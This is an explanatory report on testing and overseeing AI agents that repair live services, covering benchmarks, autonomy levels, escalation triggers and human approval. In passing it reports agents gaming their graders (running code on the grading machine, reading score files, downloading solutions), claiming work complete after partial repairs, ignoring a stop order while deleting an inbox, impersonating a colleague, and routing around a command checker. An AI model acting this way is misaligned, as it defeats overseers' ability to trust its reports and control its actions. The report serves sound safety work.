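- Safety gate: a program restarts the repaired service or sets off the trigger again, and confirms that the repair is still in place. It also confirms that the agent kept to its permitted scope and left protected data intact.

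Ordinary programs do all of this, with no language model as judge, and the agent can't see the checks.

Of 3,000 runs, 2,129 passed the outcome gate, but only 1,139 of those also passed the safety gate. On one task with two planted faults, one of them in a database connection pool, the service worked within bounds after all 150 runs, but 135 of those runs failed the safety gate. Because the checks were hidden, some of these failures may reflect limits the agent hadn't been told about.

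The researchers tested ten models, each in its maker's own agent software except GLM-5.3, which ran in Claude Code. They ran each model three times on every task at each available setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Model | Runs passed | Chance of passing the same task three times running | Average cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.0% | 41.0% | $3.28 |
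| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.0% | 34.5% | $2.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44.0% | 24.2% | $3.99 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 39.3% | 17.3% | $0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.3% | 18.4% | $2.51 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 35.7% | 14.9% | $2.30 |
| GLM-5.3 | 30.7% | 9.6% | $1.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 28.0% | 9.1% | $1.14 |
| Grok 4.7 | 26.3% | 9.5% | $6.27 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 25.6% | 9.0% | $1.49 |

The best single configuration, GPT-6 Astra at its second-highest effort setting, passed 64.3% of the time, though the paper also gives this rate as 65% and as 60%, and its counts of passing runs differ by about 100. The ranking is uncertain because there were only 20 tasks. The 95% interval over all settings runs from 43% to 74% for GPT-6 Astra and from 39% to 69% for Claude Opus 5.5.

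An agent with a 59% chance of passing each run, whatever the task, would pass three runs in a row only 21% of the time. GPT-6 Astra's figure is twice that because its success depended heavily on the task. It passed every run on three tasks and none on four others. Each of the other models had its own strengths and weaknesses, so an average score is a poor guide to how well an agent will handle a particular company's faults.

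Many agents stopped after repairing only part of the damage. On the twelve tasks with more than one planted fault, agents made every correction in the researchers' reference solution in 964 runs and passed 53% of them. In another 595 runs, they made only some of the corrections and passed 2.5%, although they declared the work complete in 549 of those runs.

### Complete repairs that still failed

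Agents usually found the right repair quickly. Half of them took the first correct action within 3.3 minutes, and in 1,638 of the 2,967 runs with usable records, they took every action in the reference solution. Only 966 of those 1,638 runs (59%) passed, and the other 672 failed even though the agents had applied the complete fix.

About half of those failures, 340, were failures of the outcome gate alone. In some, the repair was still taking effect when the agent declared success, because a restart was in progress or a queue was still draining. More often, the agent hadn't dealt with damage left by the fault, such as duplicated records or a long backlog. Most of these systems never came back within bounds during the three minutes of measurement.

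An agent can estimate how long a backlog will last. If a fault stops the order service's confirmation emails for an hour while 20 orders arrive each second, 72,000 emails will be waiting. If the repaired mail program sends 25 a second while 20 new ones arrive, the backlog shrinks by five a second and lasts four hours. The repair is correct, but many customers will still wait hours for an email. Adding enough mail workers to send 60 a second would clear the backlog in 30 minutes, but the agent should plan and check this further change like any other.

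In another 329 runs, the system failed a safety check. Fu and colleagues describe these as agents undoing their own success. In 145 runs, the agent moved a maintenance job to a time that was still unsafe. In 38, it corrected the size of a connection pool and then raised it past the permitted maximum. The same could happen at the order service if 80 connections solved the problem and the agent then tried 120 for extra safety. That setting would allow 24,000 connections to a database that slows down at 11,000.

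### Declaring early and waiting quietly

So many agents declared success too early. Yet agents that declared soon after their last correct action passed more often than those that took longer:

| What the agent did after the complete fix | Runs | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Declared success within 2 minutes | 441 | 71.7% |
| Declared after 2 to 10 minutes | 782 | 59.9% |
| Declared after 10 minutes or more | 143 | 18.6% |
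| Made no further change | 638 | 69.6% |
| Made further changes | 931 | 53.0% |

These results are compatible because an agent doesn't necessarily spend the time before declaring on waiting. An agent that takes ten minutes may be watching quietly, or it may be changing one setting after another. An agent that declares at once still gets a soak period, because the test leaves the system alone for three minutes before the verdict. Declaring early did no harm if the repair was complete and needed only a minute to take effect, but it failed when a long backlog or damaged data remained.

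The comparison is also observational, since the researchers recorded how long agents took rather than assigning the times. Task difficulty doesn't explain the whole difference. Within single tasks, agents that declared in under two minutes did better than those that took five or more on 11 of the 12 tasks with enough runs to compare, by 20 percentage points on average. But runs of the same task can go differently, and an agent that sees errors continuing has good reason to keep working, so the errors may have caused the delay. Fu and colleagues also don't give a pass rate for agents that waited ten minutes and changed nothing, which is needed to judge passive waiting. An experiment could answer the question by randomly selecting half the runs and withdrawing the agent's permission to make changes in them as soon as the complete fix is in place.

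For a live repair, it is sensible to separate making changes from checking them. Once the agent has made its last planned change, the gateway withdraws the agent's write permission, and another program runs the soak and the other checks. If a check fails, the agent returns to diagnosis, and any new change goes through the whole loop again. This prevents needless adjustments without relying on the agent to judge when it has finished.

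More thinking helped only a little. Across the eight models with five effort settings, the pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, while the average cost of a run rose from $1.46 to $3.38. The 95% interval for the gain is -4.8 to 13.8 points, so there may be no benefit. Muse Spark 1.3, which has six settings, was the exception, with its pass rate rising from 23% to 42%.

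### What other tests from 2026 measure

Incident-Arena's agents often had the right repair but spoiled or abandoned it. *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (Qi, Luan and colleagues, 2026) examines an earlier step, choosing a repair after a diagnosis. Its test, R2Act, contains 302 incidents recorded on a demonstration shop. The strongest versions of five models named the faulty service in 91.4% to 99.7% of incidents but proposed a valid repair in only 36.8% to 60.3%. Even when a model correctly identified both the service and the type of fault, it chose an invalid repair 39.5% to 62.0% of the time. No model proposed a valid repair for any DNS fault.

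These figures probably exaggerate the problem. A plan counts as valid only if it is on a list prepared for the incident, and nearly 30% of the invalid plans had a plausible action in an unacceptable form. Even a simple fixed rule that was given the correct diagnosis reached only 59.9%, about the same as the best model. The researchers also replayed the Qwen model's plans on a running system. In 146 of 302 incidents, the plan was on the list and restored the service within 75 seconds. They did not count plans that worked but were not on the list.

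R2Act also allows only one plan. In SREGym, where agents can act, observe and try again, a wrong diagnosis mattered less. Agents repaired the system in 22% to 62% of runs after a wrong diagnosis and in 68% to 89% after a right one. Clark and colleagues found that agents had a larger weakness with unfamiliar kinds of failure. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 both diagnosed and repaired 60.8% of the problems taken from older tests, but only 28.2% of 13 new ones, which included disk errors and overloads that outlast their cause. No agent identified both parts of such an overload, the aggressive retries and the shortage of capacity. If an agent corrects only one of them, the service may recover and then fail again at the next burst of traffic, so it is worth repeating the trigger before closing the incident.

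People still do much better than agents in the only test here that includes people. *DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) contains 106 problems on running PostgreSQL databases. Human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of them, compared with 17.9% for the best automated system. Across all 848 automated runs, agents restored the database in 19.6% but did so safely in only 12.4%, so more than a third of the apparent successes broke a safety rule. Two of the eight automated systems ran on GPT-5.5, which is no longer a leading model.

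A newer database test suggests that this work is still hard for current models. *DiagDBench* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) checks a repair by rerunning the user's own queries and comparing their run times with those from before the fault. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with 56.24, and most other agents scored below 45. The test uses only problems on which an older model had done badly, and its scores include the quality of a written report, so they can't be compared directly with the 17.9%.

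All of these tests present one incident at a time. SRE-Marathon, by Tian and colleagues, plants about 60 overlapping faults in an hour, many of them through ordinary-looking changes to code or settings that have passed the usual tests. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 points out of 100, almost all of them for grouping alerts and finding causes. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults while they were active, partly because each fault lasts only four to twelve minutes and the agent gets one turn every two minutes. In one run, Claude Code named the right service but tried three wrong repairs before reaching the correct rollback. By then the test was two minutes from removing the fault, which was too late for the rollback to work.

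SRE-Marathon's most useful measurement compares the number of failed and slow requests when an agent responds to faults with the number when the same faults run with no agent. One simple agent running Kimi K2.5 resulted in 50.5% more failed and slow requests than having no agent, while the best result, with GPT-5.6 Luna, was 22.6% fewer. A test that counts only successful repairs can't show that an agent has made the service worse overall.

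| Test | Models | When it checks a repair | Does it look for other damage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident-Arena | The ten listed above | For three minutes, and after a restart or a new trigger | Yes |
| InfraBench | 18 combinations, including Claude Fable 5, Grok 4.5, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K3 | At once, and on some tasks after a restart or under load | On some tasks |
| SREGym | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.5 | When the agent says it has finished | Not as a separate check |
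| SRE-Marathon | Kimi K2.5, GPT-5.6 Luna | Throughout the run | Yes, against a run with no agent |
| DBA-Bench | GPT-5.5 and others | After the repair | Yes |
| DiagDBench | GPT-6 Astra and others | By running the user's queries again | Partly |
| R2Act | Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax, DeepSeek, GLM | Within 75 seconds | Only by restricting the valid plans |

These results depend heavily on the model. In InfraBench, Claude Code's average score was 52.6% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 89.2% with Claude Fable 5, which completed 77.8% of its attempts perfectly. SREGym's results with Sonnet 4.6 therefore probably understate what current agents can do.

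### Testing one's own agent

A company can't learn much about its own agent from these averages, and published reports from live use have a different weakness. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of research, notes that every such report comes from the operator that built the agent. A private test needs fewer tasks than a published one, but it should resemble the company's own system and faults. For the order service, it could go like this:

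1. Build a copy of the service with realistic traffic. Run it without a fault, and use the measurements to set the bounds for a healthy service.
2. Plant a defect, such as a version of the program that leaks connections. Hide the program that plants it.
3. Write the five final checks, and store them where the agent can't reach them.
4. Apply a repair that engineers know is good. It must pass. If it fails, the checks are too strict or the copy is unstable.
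5. Run the test with an agent that does nothing. It must fail. If it passes, the fault clears by itself and the test can't show that a repair worked.
6. Restart every replica and change nothing else. This must fail too, unless a restart really cures the fault.
7. Add cases in which no change is right.
8. Run the real agent many times on each case, and compare the harm to customers with the harm in the do-nothing run.

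Fu and colleagues carried out the fourth and fifth steps for every task in Incident-Arena. All 20 reference repairs passed and all 20 do-nothing runs failed. They repeat both steps in every experiment because a change to the copy can break a check without anyone noticing.

The defect in the second step should be real. Many testing tools create only a symptom, for example by dropping network packets. Clark and colleagues point out that the only true remedy is then to stop the tool, from which we learn nothing about repair. In some older tests, the tool also runs as a visible program in the cluster, so an agent can find it and switch it off.

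Agents may also interfere with the checks. In an early version of Incident-Arena, Claude Opus 5 ran its own code on the machine that graded it. In InfraBench, one combination of model and software ran the grading script and read the files that held the scores, and another downloaded the published solution twice.

The agent should have the same tools and permissions in the test as in live use. The survey describes 900 experiments on a live 5G network core in which access to tools raised agents' average repair success from 10.9% to 61.1%. A test with different tools would therefore be a poor guide to how the agent will perform in live use.

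Most tests leave out cases in which the right choice is to change nothing. An agent that has faced only broken systems has always had something to gain by acting. Fu and colleagues compared 12 other tests and found only one, ORCA-bench, that fully includes such cases, with 195 fault-free cases out of 1,079. Incident-Arena itself has none, and ORCA-bench uses recorded data, so its agents can't change anything.

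For the order service, one case might be a faulty sensor that reports high latency while customers are fine. Another might be a slow replica that recovers in two minutes without help. A third might be an outage at the payment company, which nobody at the shop can repair. The do-nothing run must pass all three cases, and the agent fails if it changes the live system. The agent may still investigate, and in the third case it should tell a person.

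Alerts that need no change can matter as much as real faults. If a service has 100 alerts a week and 60 need no change, an agent that wrongly acts on a fifth of those 60 makes 12 needless changes to a live system each week, however good its repairs are.

The number of runs limits what the test can show. An agent that fails 30% of the time has a 34% chance of passing three runs in a row. Twenty clean runs are good evidence that the failure rate is below about 14%, and 300 are equally good evidence that it is below about 1%. A team can probably do 300 runs of a common repair, such as changing a connection limit, but not of every repair the agent might try.

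## How much the agent may do alone, and when it must call a person

Once a company has tested its agent, it still has to decide which repairs the agent may make without asking. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe how Google decides this, using five levels of autonomy. Software watches for alerts at every level, and the levels differ in who does the rest:

| Level | Investigates | Approves a repair | Carries it out | Directs a repair with several steps |
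|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| L1 | Software | Person | Person | Person |
| L2 | Software | Person | Software | Person |
| L3 | Software | Software | Software | Person |
| L4 | Software | Software | Software | Software |

At L1, an agent would report that the order service's connection pool is full and suggest a limit of 80, and an engineer would make the change. At L2, the agent would prepare the change and wait for approval. At L3, it would make the change itself and often notify an engineer. At L4, it would manage the whole incident, including rolling back and trying something else if the new limit made things worse.

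Each level requires stronger evidence than the one before. L1 requires only that the tools exist and engineers use them. L2 requires that the agent's proposals be reliable and that the company have a safe way for software to carry them out. For L3, the agent must show sustained, statistically significant success on a narrow kind of incident. For L4, it must also handle incidents that no simple playbook covers.

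Every night, Google tests its agents on recent incidents, using records that engineers have checked. When an engineer marks an incident as mitigated, software suggests a precise record of what ended it, and the engineer accepts, corrects or rejects that record. An agent's proposed repair counts as correct only if it matches the record exactly, down to the program and version to roll back. This strictly tests whether the agent agrees with engineers, but it tests safety less directly, because a different repair might also have worked and the matching one could still do harm at a busier hour.

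All of this comes from the company itself, and its best measurements are of tools that help engineers make repairs themselves. In a controlled comparison, giving engineers an AI-written hypothesis about the cause cut the average time to mitigate an incident by 10%. Dashboards that automatically gather evidence cut it by about 44% for the incidents they support. Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that AI Operator, the agent that makes repairs, has run on thousands of incidents, but they don't report how often its repairs worked or did harm.

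### AI Operator and the emergency stop

AI Operator is the first to respond to an alert. It works roughly like this:

1. It investigates several possible causes at once, guided by examples of how engineers handled similar incidents.
2. It chooses a repair. For a minor incident it goes ahead at L3. For a critical operation it works at L2, so an engineer must accept the repair first.
3. It waits for a set time. If the alert clears, it stops.
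4. If the alert persists, it investigates again and plans a new repair.
5. If it can't find the cause, or the situation falls outside its limits, it calls an engineer and posts its whole investigation on the incident page.

Engineers can follow the agent's reasoning and redirect it at any step. But a cleared alert is weak evidence that the problem is fixed. Google also lists planning a new repair after a failed one under L4, so "L3" may understate how much the agent does alone.

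A minor incident can still lead to a dangerous repair, so the agent's level must depend on the action as well as the incident. Actus, Google's gateway, adjusts the level for each request. If an agent requests an action at L3 and Actus finds a high risk or an unusual state, Actus lowers the request to L2 and sends it to an engineer for approval. Draining a group of machines might go ahead on a quiet night but need approval at a regional peak. The risk assessment also considers releases under way, other incidents, and how much of the service's error budget remains. An error budget is the amount of failure a team is willing to accept over a period.

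Engineers also have an emergency stop, the "Red Button", which can pause every agent action in progress, block new ones, or withdraw L3 permission across the company. The stop works at the gateway, so it doesn't depend on the agent obeying. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an agent that disobeyed a safety researcher. She told it to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and carried on when she told it to stop.

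Pausing an action doesn't undo it. If an engineer presses the button when an update has reached 66 of the order service's 200 replicas, the service keeps running with two different connection limits. The engineer therefore needs a list of unfinished actions, with steps for reversing each one. The button also has to work during the worst outages. In the DynamoDB failure, many of the engineers' tools relied on the system that had broken.

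### How much trust a clean record earns

Suppose an agent has handled 300 independent incidents without a harmful action. If its true rate of harmful actions were 1%, the chance of this record would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, so the company can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. Dividing three by the number of incidents handled without harm gives a good estimate of this upper limit.

| Clean trials | Highest plausible rate of harmful actions | Time needed at six incidents a week |
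|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 3 weeks |
| 60 | 5% | 10 weeks |
| 300 | 1% | 50 weeks |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Almost 10 years |

If one of the trials does harm, the company needs 473 trials instead of 300 to support the same 1% limit. Even 1% may be too high, since an agent that makes 1,000 repairs a year would do harm about ten times at that rate.

The result applies only to incidents like the ones the agent has handled. Three hundred successful drains on quiet nights are weak evidence about draining at peak hours and no evidence about changing a connection limit. The trials must also be independent. If 250 of the 300 incidents came from the same leaking program, the company has tested only about 51 faults, which supports a limit of only about 6%. A new version of the model will probably arrive within the 50 weeks, and it may behave differently. Most of the trials will therefore have to come from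 a private test.

Trials at L2 can make an agent look safer than it is. Engineers reject some of its plans, and nobody finds out whether those plans would have done harm. If the company counts only the approved ones, the agent gets credit for the engineers' judgement. A rejected plan should count as a failure unless somebody shows that it would have been safe.

Engineers' approvals are poor evidence that an agent can be trusted. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, participants described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts. A company deciding whether to let an agent do more alone should look at what happened after each repair, because engineers who always approve may be doing so out of tiredness.

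The agent's level must also be able to drop. *The CASE Framework* (2026) proposes giving the agent an error budget, which counts mistakes such as exceeding its task or breaking a policy. The company gives the agent more freedom while plenty of the budget remains and returns to human review as it runs down. For example, a team might allow ten mistakes in 1,000 actions each quarter, require approval for everything except simple drains after five, and require it for everything after ten. A simple count gives a mislabelled incident the same weight as a deleted database, so the agent should lose its L3 permission immediately after one serious mistake.

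### Triggers for calling a person

Even an agent with a good record will meet incidents it shouldn't handle alone. A team can write down in advance when the agent must stop. The thresholds here are only examples for the order service:

| Trigger | Example threshold | Why the agent should stop |
|---|---|---|
| No tested undo | Nobody has run this undo on a replica in the past 30 days | A bad change may have no way back |
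| Health worse after a rollback | Two minutes later, the share of failed requests is still 0.1 percentage points above its level before the change | Something else is wrong, or the overload now sustains itself |
| Conflicting or missing signals | Errors look normal but orders have fallen by 20%, or no measurements arrive for 60 seconds | The agent can't tell help from harm |
| No retries left | Three repairs have failed, or repairs have caused 100,000 failed requests | The diagnosis is probably wrong |
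| Unknown action | The gateway's list doesn't include the command | Nobody has worked out what it takes to undo |
| Wider scope | The next step would touch a second service or another team's data | More users are at risk, and somebody else should decide |

The retry limit deals with the danger that an agent will make one wrong decision, then make the situation worse with further actions based on it. Venkata, an engineer at the hearing-aid company Starkey Hearing, describes this danger in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026).

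Claude Code's "auto mode" has a trigger of this kind. A separate model checks risky commands before they run, and when it blocks one, the agent may look for a safer way to do the task. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and calls the user, or ends the process if no user is present. This limit matters because an agent normally responds to a refusal by trying something else, and one of those attempts may be a dangerous command that the checker misses.

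Calling a person too readily also has a downside. *Assured autonomy* (2025) describes the choice as a trade-off between delay and false alarms. Suppose the order service is failing 1,667 requests a second and an engineer takes ten minutes to respond. If the agent waits, about a million requests fail. If it acts at once and its repair works, it prevents nearly all of those failures. If the repair is wrong, failures double for the four minutes it takes to notice and undo it, adding 400,000 to the original million. On average, acting first leads to fewer failures unless the repair is wrong more than 71% of the time.

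If a wrong repair would destroy a day's orders, the agent should instead wait for an engineer unless the chance of a mistake is below about 0.1%. The service takes one order for every 500 requests, so waiting ten minutes loses about 2,000 orders, while the mistake would lose 1.7 million. A tested way to undo the repair is therefore a better reason to act alone than a confident diagnosis. An agent with a tested undo can start the repair and call an engineer at the same time.

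### Why the triggers should be outside the agent

An agent that has misread a fault may also misjudge whether it is stuck. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In 68 runs (72%), the log contained evidence against the agents' mistake before the run failed. In 88% of those 68 runs, no agent acted on the evidence. Most often, an agent received it and never mentioned it. In 19 runs, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on anyway. One checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated", then reported the gyms as verified.

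An agent, tool or checking program flagged a problem in 31% of the 95 runs, but no response completely removed the mistaken belief or plan. The agents typically changed their next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem. Restoring an agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56, the error came from the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so the restored agent would have repeated it.

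Successful responses are absent partly because the researchers collected only failed runs, and a run that recovered fully would probably have succeeded. The study therefore can't show how often agents catch their own mistakes. A language model, Claude, did the annotation. In 59% of the 88 runs with human labels, it placed the start of the error within one step of the human's "decisive" step, though the two labels mark slightly different things. The agents were also answering general questions and writing programs in test environments, which is quite different from repairing a live service.

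Still, the study gives a good reason to put some triggers outside the agent. Wang and colleagues judged that an independent checker reading the unused evidence could have addressed 74% of the errors, and a rule that stops stalled runs could have addressed 40%. They didn't test either by rerunning the agents. But a stall rule is easy to add, and a case from outside the 95 shows how one could help. An agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It changed the name on its own account to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A program that counted turns without progress could have called a person after ten turns.

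The software around the agent needs monitoring too. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, the model provider's content filter crashed the agent that coordinated the others. In 25 of those 26 runs, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had given. During a live repair, the system should always call a person after a crash.

Outside triggers work best when they are simple counts and comparisons, such as the number of failed repairs. A language model used as the outside checker also makes mistakes. In a test on 52 real actions that went beyond what users had asked for, an early version of Anthropic's checker let 17% through. In most of these misses, the checker identified the danger but treated a vague instruction as permission. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the checker so that they can't lead it to a bad decision.

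The agent should still be able to call for help itself. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) lets an agent decline a task by giving a reason, such as insufficient evidence or a conflict between policies. The system then finds the right person. If an agent declines often, it may be missing a tool or have limits that don't fit its work.

### Writing the response in advance

A trigger can also start a prepared response. In *AIR*, Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) describe rules with three parts: a tool whose use activates the rule, a check for a particular kind of harm, and instructions for dealing with it. One rule activates when the agent runs Python code. The agent then checks whether it has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected directory. If so, it deletes the copy, confirms no other sensitive files are exposed, ends its original task, and writes a new rule to block similar plans.

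At the order service, a rule could apply after any change to the connection limit. If the database's response time then stayed above a set value for a minute, the rule would restore the old limit, stop the repair and call an engineer.

Xiao and colleagues tested AIR with GPT-5, now an old model. They compared the written instructions with letting the agent work out its own response:

| Setting | Own response | Written response |
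|---|---|---|
| Simulated household robot | 81.0% successful, 28.7 seconds | 92.3% successful, 22.2 seconds |
| Web browser | 76.6% successful, 34.6 seconds | 97.7% successful, 25.9 seconds |

In the browser, AIR dealt with 43 of the 44 incidents it detected, but failed to detect three others. In a separate test with 100 coding tasks, incidents fell from 54 in the first round to six in the second and none in the third, as the agent added and refined its blocking rules. The rounds reused the same tasks, so the drop is weak evidence about new kinds of fault. AIR raised no false alarms on 85 harmless tasks, which is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3.5%. It also made harmless tasks take at least 40% longer.

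Xiao and colleagues wrote these rules knowing which risks each test contained. When GPT-5 wrote the rules instead, AIR detected 85% to 96% of incidents, depending on the setting, and some rules included impossible repairs, such as restoring a deleted file. AIR also relies on the agent to decide whether harm has occurred, so it will miss any evidence the agent overlooks. For a live service, it would be better to keep the written response but have the gateway run the check, using measurements where possible.

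### While the agent waits

After calling a person, the agent should leave the system in the best state already measured, usually the last checkpoint where health was good. If 20 replicas passed their checks with the new limit but health worsened at 66, the agent should go back to 20. It shouldn't leave an update half finished, because nobody has tested that mixture.

The gateway then withdraws the agent's write permission and releases any lock the agent holds, so that the engineer can work. The agent can keep reading measurements. Any program that would make a change permanent, such as the one that empties a holding directory of deleted files, also has to wait, or the change may become irreversible before the engineer arrives.

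Doing nothing can also be dangerous. *Relic* (2026) lists the choices while a person's decision is pending: wait, slow down, carry on, or postpone only the irreversible actions. CHAP lets an agent give a question a default answer that takes effect if nobody replies in time. This default should never authorise an irreversible action. For a live repair, it should be something the team has already approved, such as rejecting some requests to prevent a collapse.

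The engineer also needs a good handover. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends five items, which might look like this at the order service:

- The original task, word for word: "Clear the latency alert on the order service."
- What has happened: the agent raised the limit to 80 on 66 replicas at 14:02 and rolled back at 14:09. All 200 replicas now have a limit of 50.
- Why the agent stopped: two minutes after the rollback, 0.4% of requests were failing, compared with 0.1% before the change.
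- What the agent needs to resume: its saved state and the current version of every setting it read.
- A suggested next step, marked as a suggestion: look for slow database queries.

During a live repair, the agent also needs to tell the engineer how to undo each change still in place, how long the undo takes, and when it will stop being possible. It also needs to report the evidence against its own diagnosis, because without it the engineer may accept a mistaken diagnosis. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that an agent will often leave such evidence out, so a separate program could search the logs for it.

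CHAP also requires a person to accept a handover before it takes effect. If nobody accepts within, say, five minutes, the system should call the next person. When the engineer has finished, the agent must read everything again before it resumes, because the engineer has changed the system since the agent saved its state.

### What human approval catches

A person can know things the agent can't measure, such as that a sale starts in ten minutes. People also catch some mistakes when asked to approve every action. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. The 34 people who had to approve or block each action individually blocked about 60% of those seven. Almost a third of their wrong approvals were for one harmless-looking action, a call to the airport to confirm a flight.

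Asking people less often didn't make them stricter. Another 35 participants wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about. Overall, they let through 60% of excessive actions, compared with 40% in the group that decided on each action individually. Yan recruited some participants later, so assignment to the two groups wasn't fully random. The study also used only 18 actions, so it can't show what happens after hundreds.

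Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a larger test with longer sessions. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of 1,053 paid testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

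Human review added very little to the automatic check. The testers caught only six commands that the checker had allowed, so the two together would have caught 89.6%.

These are a vendor's own figures, published to justify making auto mode the default. The testers worked in a test environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, so an engineer on call would probably take more care. But real users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, and Anthropic suspects that many do so by reflex. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

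Tired reviewers contribute to real damage too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt showed a command without its effects. Approving `python3 setup.py`, for example, allows whatever code is in that file to run.

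Approval also takes time. If half of the order service's requests are failing, 1.5 million will fail during a five-minute wait for an engineer. And if an agent handles 100 incidents a week and needs about 1.6 approvals for each, as in Waghmare and Sufi's replay of recorded runs, engineers will have to answer 160 approval requests a week.

The best remedy is to ask rarely and ask about whole plans. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections are surely about taste rather than danger, but people are at least reading the plans. The request should also describe the effect. An engineer can judge a request like "Raise the limit to 80 on 66 replicas, allowing up to 11,980 database connections; the undo takes ten minutes, and we tested it today", but not one that only names a settings file.

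*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests rotating reviewers between tasks, auditing old approvals, and choosing reviewers who don't benefit from approving a plan. A team could also use Anthropic's method and slip harmless copies of bad plans into the queue to measure how many its reviewers catch.

Experienced users may shift from approving actions to watching for trouble. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted agents more often. On a live service, watching works only if the person can interrupt the agent before it does damage. PocketOS's founder was watching when the agent deleted the company's data in nine seconds.

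### Keeping people able to take over

Papapanagiotou and colleagues think it is counterproductive to preserve manual repair skills when manual repair can't keep up with the amount of work, and they want engineers to design the limits on agents instead. But AI Operator hands over the incidents it can't solve, so somebody still has to be able to solve them. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) warns that automation can leave people with the rare, difficult cases while taking away the routine practice that prepares people for them.

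Suppose ten engineers share 40 repairs a week, or four each. If an agent takes over the 36 easiest, each engineer makes only one repair every two and a half weeks, always a hard one. Regular drills without the agent seem well worth the effort, because they keep engineers practiced enough to help when the agent hands over a repair.

### Amazon's tighter controls in 2026

Amazon's experience shows how hard it can be to find out what a company has changed after an outage. In December 2025, a failure affected AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on Amazon's cloud. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* relays a Financial Times report, citing four unnamed people, that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

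Amazon disputes this in a statement from February 2026. It says an engineer set up access permissions incorrectly, and that this error could have caused the same problem with any tool. It adds that the failure affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer contacted the company about it. Even so, Amazon introduced new safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production.

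*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's shopping website had four serious incidents in one week in March, including one that kept customers from checking out for six hours. Internal documents obtained by several outlets describe a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 of the most important retail systems, according to The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*. The reset was meant to add "controlled friction" to changes while the company built longer-term safeguards. A Financial Times article, *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes.

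Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It says only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, according to Amazon, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Amazon denies only that it has special rules for AI users, so extra checks on every change to critical systems would fit both its denial and the leaked documents. It is still disputed whether the sign-off rule for AI-assisted changes ever existed. In its statements, Amazon doesn't say whether the mandatory peer review has reduced outages.

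In the wiki incident, the AI tool gave bad advice to a person, who followed it and changed the live system. Amazon concedes that the mistake spread further than its systems should have allowed. A second engineer might have spotted the error, but a limit on how much one change could affect would have helped even if nobody had.

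## Changes to physical equipment

If an agent sets the temperature target for a server hall too high, it can restore the old setting in a second, but the hall stays hot until the equipment has removed the heat. Other physical changes can't be undone at all, such as the damage when a robot arm hits something or the wear on a compressor that starts and stops all night. An agent that controls equipment therefore has to keep the equipment in conditions it can recover from.

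The steps of the basic loop that rely on undo need substitutes:

| In software | In physical equipment | In a server hall |
|---|---|---|
| Release in stages | Small, bounded moves | Change the target by at most 0.5 °C, then wait |
| Rollback | A trusted fallback controller | Return control to the simple rules that ran the cooling before |
| Escalation | A safe resting state, then a call to a person | Run all the cooling at full power until an engineer arrives |

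Small changes matter because a plant may have only one main chiller, which leaves the agent no other unit to test a change on first or to use as a control. Engineers also have to design in advance the state that equipment will go into when its controller stops, because physical processes continue without it. For example, running servers keep heating the hall, and an aircraft keeps flying.

### A fallback that takes over in time

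The Simplex architecture lets an untrusted controller run equipment under supervision. It has three parts:

- The advanced controller normally runs the equipment. It can be a neural network or a language model, and nobody has to prove that it is safe.
- The safety controller is simpler. Engineers have verified that it keeps the equipment safe, though perhaps inefficiently.
- The decision module monitors the equipment and switches to the safety controller while that controller can still recover.

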